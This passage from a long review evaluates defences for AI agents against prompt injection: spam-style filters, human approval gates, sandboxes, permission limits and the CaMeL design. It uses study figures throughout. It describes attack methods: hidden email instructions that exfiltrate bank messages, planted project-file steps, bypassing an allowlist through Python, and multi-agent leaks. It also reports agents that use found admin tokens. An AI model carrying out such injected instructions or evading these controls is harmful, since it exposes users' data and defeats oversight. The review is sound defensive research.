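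This gives 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.75), or about 12%. Someone now acts on the filter's alarms, but the filter is no more accurate than before.

The calculation assumes that the owner can block the person and not just the address. If a stranger uses a new address for every message, the figure returns to 93%. If the owner blocked everyone whose message triggered an alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give a colleague who sends 100 honest messages a 63% chance of being blocked. Someone would therefore have to review the alarms, and none of the tests above measured how often such a review identifies an attacker in time.

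The closest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues. When they let the defending model remember the attacker's earlier attempts, successful attacks fell from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. This memory helps only if the attempts reach the same assistant, and an attacker can avoid that by practising on a separate account.

Defenders also argue that a guardrail need not be perfect if other controls limit what a hijacked agent can do. Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of defence rather than relying on the model alone. *AutoDojo* (2026) provides some evidence for controls outside the model. It tested defences against an adaptive attacker that needs few resources and found that some still gave protection, especially those built into the system around the model, as CaMeL is. If a filter misses an attack, the harm depends on what the agent can then do and whether anyone has to approve the action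 first.

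## Do approval gates stop dangerous actions?

An approval gate gives a person the chance to stop dangerous actions that the model and the filter have missed. Experiments suggest that people refuse many dangerous actions when they expect to see them, but rarely refuse one that appears among dozens of harmless requests, as it would in ordinary work. More informative approval prompts seem to help, but the evidence comes from short tests in which dangerous actions were common.

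### What an approver has to get right

To stop the theft from the inbox, the user must notice that the request to forward the bank messages differs from the last twenty requests, understand what approving it would do, know whether forwarding the messages is part of the task, and refuse. A failure at any step lets the action through. A user who succeeded at each step 80% of the time would stop only 41% of dangerous actions (0.8⁴).

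People often don't notice that an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, including a mail agent that steals data after reading a malicious email. Only 8.6% of participants perceived the attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it. The experiment measured whether people became suspicious while working, not whether they would refuse an approval request, but a user who suspects nothing has little reason to refuse.

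In the email example, it is easy to tell what the user authorised, because summarising emails doesn't require sending any. It would be much harder if the user had asked the assistant to deal with the morning's correspondence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. They can learn little about any of this from a prompt that shows only a command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers leave oversight to users while giving them almost none of the tools it requires.

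### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. They may be, but the approval rate can't show it, because most of the commands deserve approval:

approval rate = (share dangerous × miss rate) + (share harmless × (1 − false-alarm rate))

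Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they want the work done differently. They would approve 96.9% of all requests if they refused every dangerous one, and 97.0% if they approved every dangerous one.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no to an agent. They probably read plans more closely than single commands. But a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or doesn't do what they asked, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users approve.

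The approval rate also leaves out actions that ran without an approval prompt. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and Anthropic says a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

To measure the miss rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which a classifier, instead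 of the user, reviews the agent's tool calls.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands (95% Wilson interval 11.6% to 15.8%), and the classifier blocked 89%. The classifier blocked 800 of the 910 commands that the testers approved, whereas the testers blocked 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone.

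The result for people is more reliable than the result for the classifier. Anthropic doesn't report how many different dangerous commands it used, and if many testers saw the same few, the 1,053 trials contain much less information about the classifier than they seem to. The experiment also didn't measure false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate, would produce this pattern. But testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, which could explain some of the drop. Fatigue also can't explain the whole problem, because testers allowed about 83%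 of dangerous commands even early on.

The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing they approved could do real harm. A developer working on a live customer database would probably take more care. But people also tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, and the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make a command look routine.

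The study supports the new default in a product Anthropic sells, so an independent repeat would be valuable. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant prompts. But Willison also notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

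Some evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have used each one for different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm in ordinary use.

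### Rare dangers and tired reviewers

People did much better in a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player missed about a third of the threats, compared with 86% for Anthropic's testers. But the game warned players about threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were dangerous.

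Research on visual search may explain part of the difference. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people become less willing to say a target is present when targets are rare, so they find fewer real targets and raise fewer false alarms. Targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

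Reading a command differs from searching an X-ray, so the effect may be larger or smaller for approval gates. But if it runs in the same direction, a test in which a third or half of the requests are dangerous will make a gate look more effective than it would be in ordinary use.

Attention can also fall over time. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that a trained and motivated analyst's ability to spot threats can begin to decline in under 20 minutes. Over months, it is harder to tell fatigue from justified trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews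 to the last. Approval of human-written changes didn't rise over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it with fewer comments. Reviewing a finished change also differs from approving a command in the middle of a task.

If people do tire, sending them more requests can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls as requests accumulate, and finds that safety is highest when the gate refers only some actions to the reviewer. This is a result about a model, not about real people, but the arithmetic is simple:

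chance of stopping an action = chance the gate asks about it × chance the person refuses when asked

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, one of them dangerous. If the gate sends all 500 to a person who refuses 5% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, the chance of stopping the dangerous one is 5%. Now suppose the gate sends only the 20 actions that look riskiest. If the dangerous one is among them 80% of the time, and a less tired reviewer refuses it 40% of the time, the chance is 32%. The 80% and 40% are invented, and the advantage disappears if the gate is bad at picking out dangerous actions.

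### Letting users write the rules

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to let users decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond them.

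Participants used one of three permission designs. In the first, they approved or denied every action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions, let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. In the third, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

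| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

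Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. The "never" rules blocked another 31 overreaching actions. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action without affecting any necessary one, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never".

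It isn't clear why this group approved so much. The "never" rules had already removed some actions that cautious people would have refused, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group blocked less even when the automatic blocks are included. Participants may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants about particular actions, and some later approved actions they had said the assistant should never take. This happened in 24 of the 56 cases where they were asked to approve such an action.

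The study's "overreach" isn't always harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and many people would welcome. The pattern is the same without that call. Participants approved 32% of the remaining overreaching requests when they decided on every action, 40% with automated review and 61% with their own rules.

Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the full comparison isn't fully randomised. The gaps were slightly larger in the original random sample, but its rules group had only 16 people. A short simulation with no real money or messages also can't show how people would refine their rules over months. Narrower categories might have made participants more willing to choose "allow" or "never". Participants reported feeling highly in control with all three designs, so a user's feeling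 of control is poor evidence that a gate works.

### How approval fails in practice

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing file access. Most came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The reports include 158 incidents of confirmed harm, such as deleted projects, as well as demonstrated attacks and known weaknesses.

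Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems. Like other incident counts, these can't be used to calculate how often approval gates miss dangerous actions. But they suggest that turning prompts off is a common contributor to harm, which a test of how carefully people read prompts would miss.

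Even a careful reader would struggle with some of the prompts, because they don't show what the command will do. In one report, a request to run a file called setup.py looked routine, but approving it allowed whatever code the file contained. Zhong and colleagues also describe a project that depends on a malicious package. The user sees an ordinary request to build the project, but the build secretly reads the user's login key and changes their settings.

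Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't necessarily review agents' actions carefully before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, the figure was 61%. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This difference doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, because heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more. However, it remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how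 long people had used agents.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, less often approved actions without careful review for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets. They may just be more careful people, but a diff also gives a reviewer something concrete to check, and several proposals for better prompts are based on the same idea.

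### Showing people the consequence

Defenders of approval gates can reasonably reply that these studies mostly tested bad approval prompts. Users might refuse more of the dangerous actions if the prompts described what each action would do instead of naming a command.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests approval gates with requests that can look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. A reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file to the source of its contents and to the user's original instruction.

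The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
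| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice scenario, the reviewer in the last version sees a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still has to judge whether this breaks the user's instruction, because the statement doesn't cover that.

Unsafe approvals fell by 56% from the first version to the last, mostly because people were given more facts. The benefit of summarising those facts is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two versions was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the summary, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The summary didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version.

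With the better prompts, volunteers refused more harmless requests (14.2%, up from 8.3%) and took about twice as long to decide. At these speeds, a user with 100 requests a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27. People might well start skimming, and Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare. The volunteers saw only 12 requests each and knew that their job was to review them.

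Information also helps only if people read it. In the browser game, the threat players missed most often was a command called "npm run analyze". They approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the log just above the prompt showed that its script would send data to an outside server. Li and colleagues concluded from their experiment with compromised agents that an effective warning should interrupt the user's work and be easy to check.

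Hossain and colleagues also used their monitoring software as a gate, without human review. It blocked any action that seemed to break the user's instructions or that it couldn't assess. For one agent, the share of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, while the share of the 120 harmless runs that were completed fell only from 86.7% to 83.3%. When the monitor could see only part of the agent's activity, the gate blocked so much that the share of harmless runs completed fell to 76.7%.

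For shell commands, software can go further and run the command to see what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs each command in an isolated container with no network connection. Caper records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model compares this report with the user's request and either keeps the result or restores the container to its earlier state. Because the approver is a model, the results show how useful the report is without the effects of human fatigue.

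The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroys a file, and on 102 safe twins with the same request and command but harmless code behind it. Without the report, the approving model blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked the command in 1.0% of the safe twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Neither a person nor a model could tell a dangerous task from its twin by reading the command, because the text is identical.

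The quality of the approver still matters. With a weaker approving model, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm didn't fall (25.5% without the report and 33.3% with it). A tired person might make similar mistakes even with good information. The tests didn't include attackers who adapt to Caper, for example by writing code that detects the container and waits until later to do damage.

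Zhong and colleagues propose asking people for approval less often as well as showing them more. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes to files in a separate layer, and the user reviews the combined result at the end and decides whether to keep it. It interrupts the user earlier only for sensitive access, such as reading a login key, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it and needed less input from the user. But the evaluation didn't measure how reliably people spot a harmful change in the final review.

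The email assistant's harness can't send a message as a trial and then take it back, but it can work out what a message contains before sending it. If a user had asked only for a summary, it could show them that the assistant is trying to send 14 messages about their bank to an address they have never written to. A user who saw such a prompt once a month might well refuse it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense if people look more carefully at rare, informative prompts than at the fiftieth request of the afternoon. None of these experiments tested prompts that were both rare and informative.

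## How much protection do sandboxes and permission limits give?

A sandbox or permission limit restricts what an agent can do, so it can still stop a theft after an attack has manipulated the model, passed the filter and obtained the user's approval. In tests on coding agents, the broadest limits stopped nearly every attack but also blocked much of the legitimate work. Most narrower limits blocked less of it, but many attacks got around them.

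### How the limits work

Coding agents come with several kinds of limit. File limits confine an agent's reads or writes to certain folders, so that it can edit a project but not the user's login settings. Network isolation blocks all outgoing connections, or all except those to listed addresses. A command allowlist permits only the listed commands, while a denylist permits everything except the listed commands. Read-only mode lets an agent inspect files and suggest changes without making any.

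Like the email assistant's list of allowed recipients, these limits apply whatever an attacker has persuaded the agent to try, and they block legitimate requests along with malicious ones. How well a limit holds depends on how the software enforces it. A harness that checks only the text of a command treats a malicious script the same as a harmless one with the same name. When the operating system blocks access to a folder, the block covers every program the agent starts. An attacker can get past a denylist with one harmful command it omits, or past an allowlist with one permitted command that can do harm.

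### On/off tests in six coding agents

In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues published HarnessSecurity-Bench, which makes the on/off comparison that earlier tests of coding agents had left out. It has 23 programming tasks, and the researchers planted misleading material in the project files, tool descriptions, databases and web services that the agent uses. In one task, for example, the maintenance notes list emptying a job queue as a required step before applying a fix. The researchers ran 2,500 trials on six harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot), all with the same model, GLM-5.2.

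After each trial, fixed checks tested for specific harmful effects, such as a deleted file or stolen data reaching the attacker's server, and others tested for the results the user had asked for. One trial could include several checks of each kind, so the attack success rate here is the share of these harmful effects that occurred, and utility is the share of the user's requirements that the agent met.

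| Control | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off → on | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction | Change in utility (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 56.3 | 98.5% | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 7.5 | 90.0% | −34.0 |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 40.4 | 97.0% | +5.2 |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 48.1 | 49.0% | −1.5 |
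| File limits | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 48.1 | 50.7% | +0.3 |
| Limits on external tools | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 28.1 | 34.1% | +0.5 |
| Ignoring settings from untrusted projects | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 35.0 | 46.5% | −20.0 |
| Filter for injected text | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 3.3 | 12.5% | −1.9 |

Network isolation lowered the attack success rate by more than seven times as many percentage points as read-only mode did, but their relative reductions were close. The attacks in the read-only tasks succeeded only 8.3% of the time with the control off, so even a perfect control could have lowered the rate by only 8.3 percentage points. The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two controls. The command allowlist prevented far more harmful effects than read-only mode in absolute terms, but a much smaller share of those that would otherwise have occurred.

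The relative reduction for read-only mode is also very uncertain, because it compares ten harmful effects with one. Treating the checks as independent gives a 95% interval of 23% to 99%, compared with 94% to more than 99% for network isolation. The real uncertainty is greater for both, since each control was tested on only two tasks. The tasks and attacks also differed from one control to another, so the table can't be used to rank the controls.

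### Where the utility went

Almost all the utility lost to network isolation was in tasks that needed the network. Of the 180 requirements that involved a network connection, agents met 163 without isolation and only 2 with it. For the other 480 requirements, the number met barely changed, from 437 to 436. Isolation would therefore barely affect an agent that never needs the network, but an agent that constantly downloads software would lose much more than the overall 24.5 points.

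In one task, the agent has to repair a project's list of dependencies, which involves installing packages from a registry. With isolation off, the installation also triggered a hidden connection that sent data to the attacker. Turning isolation on cut Claude Code off from the registry, which prevented the leak but also the installation. A rule that allowed connections only to the registry might have let the installation finish while still blocking the leak, but the trial didn't test one.

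Read-only mode had a similar effect. Of the 367 requirements that agents no longer met, 347 called for a lasting change to the project. The mode suits an agent that only reviews code, but it prevents an agent from fixing bugs.

The denylist appears to have improved utility because the attack spoiled some of the work. In one task, the planted instructions made agents copy a secret signing key into a report, which then failed the legitimate checks. Blocking the copying command kept the key out of the report. A denylist is unlikely to make an agent better at tasks that nobody has attacked.

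### How attacks got around the limits

File limits worked very differently across the harnesses, so the average doesn't describe any of them. The limits cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but success stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and fell only from 92.5% to 90% in Qwen Code. The attacks used helper programs that wrote to or deleted files outside the permitted folders. The results may differ because some limits governed only the harness's own editing tools, while others governed every program the agent ran. A buyer who knows only that a product has file limits can't tell whether they would have stopped all of these attacks or none.

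Some attacks got past the command allowlist by using a permitted command. In one Qwen Code trial, the harness blocked the agent from running the attacker's checking script directly. The agent then ran it through Python, which was on the list, and every harmful effect occurred. The script wasn't needed for the task, since another trial met all the requirements without it.

The effect of limiting external tools depended heavily on which tool the attack used. In two tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to make a privileged call that it didn't need for its work, and the limits cut harmful effects from 100 of 120 to 10 of 120. In the third task, the attacker had put false business records in a database that the agent had to consult, and the harm came through operations the agent was still allowed to perform. Harmful effects in that task fell only from 196 of 240 to 185 of 240.

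The denylist's 97% comes entirely from one task, because the attack in the other task never succeeded, even without the denylist. The researchers also used fixed attacks throughout. An attacker who found the copying command blocked would probably try another way to copy the key, so the denylist result is the most likely to shrink in an adaptive test.

Only gptme allowed a comparison with and without injection filtering, and harmful effects fell from 16 to 14 out of 60 with the filter on. The filter looks for explicit injection phrases and adds warnings, but these attacks were disguised as ordinary steps in the work. This result is weak evidence about filters in general, and stronger filters have performed much better in other tests.

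### What the auto-approve result measures

The largest change in the benchmark came from auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking for confirmation. Turning it on raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6% and utility from 77.1% to 95.4%. With auto-approve off, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the permission prompts in all six harnesses, so these results don't measure how well human approval works.

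In this comparison, a model reviewer prevented about 69% of the harmful effects but lowered utility by 18.3 points. Human reviewers might do better or worse. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that many people would do worse.

The same reviewer produced very different results in different harnesses. With it in place, 81.7% of harmful effects still occurred in Codex CLI, compared with none in Qwen Code. The harnesses may differ in which actions they send to the reviewer for approval, so some harmful actions may run without being reviewed.

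### What a buyer gets by default

Zhu and colleagues also surveyed 40 coding harnesses for ten security mechanisms, giving 400 harness-mechanism pairs. Three language models and two researchers rated each pair from official documentation and, where available, source code. They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 pairs and absent in 83. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining 112.

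Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 were opt-in, so they do nothing until the user turns them on. But the ten types of mechanism surveyed include auto-approve, which is safer when off, and logging, which records actions without stopping them. Without those two, the survey confirmed 153 protective controls, of which 81 were opt-in and 72 were on by default. The survey checked 40 products for each of the eight remaining types, so there were 320 possible controls, and it could confirm that 22.5% of them were present and on from the moment of installation.

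There is often a good reason to make a setting opt-in. Thirty of the 31 read-only modes were opt-in, and a product that started in read-only mode would frustrate most people who wanted it to write code. But an opt-in control protects only the users who turn it on. If 30% of a product's users switched on network isolation and all users faced attacks like those in the benchmark, the overall attack success rate would fall from 57.1% to about 40%, compared with 0.8% if every user switched it on.

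The raters left 69 of 130 pairs unresolved for closed-source products (53%), compared with 43 of 270 for open-source ones (16%). For injection filtering, they couldn't settle the status of any closed-source product. If a pair is unresolved, a buyer can't tell from public material whether the product has the control, but that isn't evidence that the control is missing. The buyer would have to ask the vendor whether the control exists, whether it is on by default and which operations it covers, and then confirm the answers on the installed product.

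### When an agent rarely tries anything forbidden

If no harm occurs behind a limit, the limit may have stopped it, or the agent may never have tried to cause any. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) helps separate these explanations by recording blocked attempts as well as successful ones. Three coding agents worked on small projects that contained temptations, such as a password that gave broad access or a planted instruction to send a secret token to another address. A gate between the agent and a simulated service blocked and logged any request that matched a fixed list of forbidden ones, without a person or model making the decision.

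Behind the gate, no forbidden request reached the service in 90 runs. But the log shows that agents had tried to send one in only 5 of those runs. The rate of violations is a product of two factors:

violation rate = share of runs with an attempt × share of those in which an attempt gets through

The first factor was 5.6% and the second was zero. The gate also removed a planted instruction in six other runs before the agents could read it, so it made a difference in at most 11 of the 90 runs. All five runs with an attempt used OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. In one, the agent made seven requests to a forbidden address, including one with an administrator's token it had found in a backup file. Claude Code and Codex CLI made no attempts in 60 runs.

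Dhuri had planned to repeat these runs without the gate, but a script error prevented it. The only ungated runs used projects with a different instruction file. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs, and the service refused them in 3 of the 7. The difference between the gated and ungated rates doesn't measure the gate's effect, because the instruction files differed and the ungated runs kept the planted instruction that the gate had removed from six of the gated runs. The numbers are also small, with 95% intervals of about 2% to 12% for attempts behind the gate and 8% to 29% for requests without it.

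The best reason to trust this gate is that it applies a fixed list, so it would block the same request on the thousandth attempt as it did on the first. It would become more valuable if an attacker found a way to make the agents misbehave more often. But it enforces only boundaries that somebody could write down in advance, and Dhuri notes that teams can't always list them.

The study also tested a one-page file of written rules. Attempts occurred in 3 of 45 gated runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it, too few to show whether the rules helped. The file did lower one agent's score on hidden tests in ordinary programming tasks. Codex CLI fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because it applied one rule more widely than the tasks required.

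### CaMeL and protection by design

Most of the limits described so far are the same for every task. CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, works out a separate restriction from each request. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts or summarises what the program needs, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against security policies.

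Suppose the user asks the email assistant for a summary of new mail. The program would fetch the messages, pass them to the quarantined model and display the result. The stranger's hidden lines could corrupt the summary, but the program has no step that searches for bank messages or sends anything, and the hidden lines can't add one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Untrusted data can affect which existing branch runs, but it can't create a new one.

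Some requests do require sending mail. If the user asks the assistant to forward a report to an address in a colleague's message, the program includes a sending step, and an attacker who altered the message could supply the address. The policies are meant to handle this case, for example by blocking emails that would send private data to anyone not listed on its label as a permitted reader.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the design's guarantee assumes the user's initial prompt can be trusted. If the user pasted the stranger's email into the request, the privileged model would read the hidden lines as part of its instructions.

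The program also has to limit the agent to a reasonably narrow set of actions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, one of which tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose any of them. CaMeL's policies were switched off in this test.

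The policies depend on correct labels, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter fails to add a needed label. For example, a program can reveal whether a bank balance is above some amount by leaving a variable unchanged, but the interpreter adds labels only to variables that the program changes. CaMeL has no formal proof that it prevents such leaks.

The guarantee also does not automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent fetched job applications from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. CaMeL protected each of them. The coordinating agent put a summary of the applications into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent therefore followed an injection hidden in the database and emailed the applicants' details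 to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how often agents completed legitimate tasks with and without CaMeL in two tests of such multi-agent systems. They set no security policies, so the table shows only the loss in task completion from planning before seeing the data.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo, without → with CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, without → with CaMeL |
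|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% → 84.4% (45 tasks it did not refuse) | 88.4% → 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% → 73.2% | 87.5% → 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% → 38.1% | 81.2% → 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% → 42.3% | 75.9% → 55.4% |

The loss tends to be smaller for stronger models, though Fable 5's 21-point drop in the second test is an exception. Most failures occurred because the program committed the agent to a plan too early. If an email shows that the agent needs to check a calendar, an ordinary agent can do so, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the privileged model allowed for that step in the program.

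In the same study, CaMeL lowered the average success rate of fixed attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that drop came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where attacks had succeeded 36.1% and 24.6% of the time without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so for that model the test showed a loss of 13 points and no measured benefit. The benefit could still be large against an adaptive attacker, since CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the attack is.

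Adding policies does more to reduce the agent's usefulness. When Garby and colleagues switched them on, task completion fell from 67% to 37.5% with one model and from 71% to 37.5% with another, though with only 16 tasks these figures have wide margins of error. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without the policies and in none of 588 with them. In this test, separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks, and the policies blocked the few that remained but cut task completion by almost half.

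Two later tests of CaMeL were less favourable than the account in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes it as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In a test for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that in many of the runs where CaMeL blocked an attack, the agent also failed the user's task, so some attacks may have failed because the agent stopped early. Both papers present rival systems and ran CaMeL in their own set-ups, which may have made it look worse than it is.

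Security guarantees reduce an agent's usefulness by varying amounts. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose program can declare in advance that it will use a particular piece of untrusted data. With its rules always on, Randori completed between 65% and 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

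### What a permitted channel can carry

Randori could not have used rules about where data may go to detect that the payment file was false, because the user had asked the agent to act on that file. More generally, any limit that leaves an agent useful must permit some channel, and harm can come through it.

The harm may be limited to bad information. In an example from *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a user asked an agent to book a hotel whose reviews contained an attacker's recommendation for a different hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the attacker's text. The policy allowed this because users are entitled to read public reviews. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that fake cookie banners could deceive agents that operate a computer through its screen, even under a CaMeL-style design. That design used 1.88 times as many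 tokens as an undefended agent.

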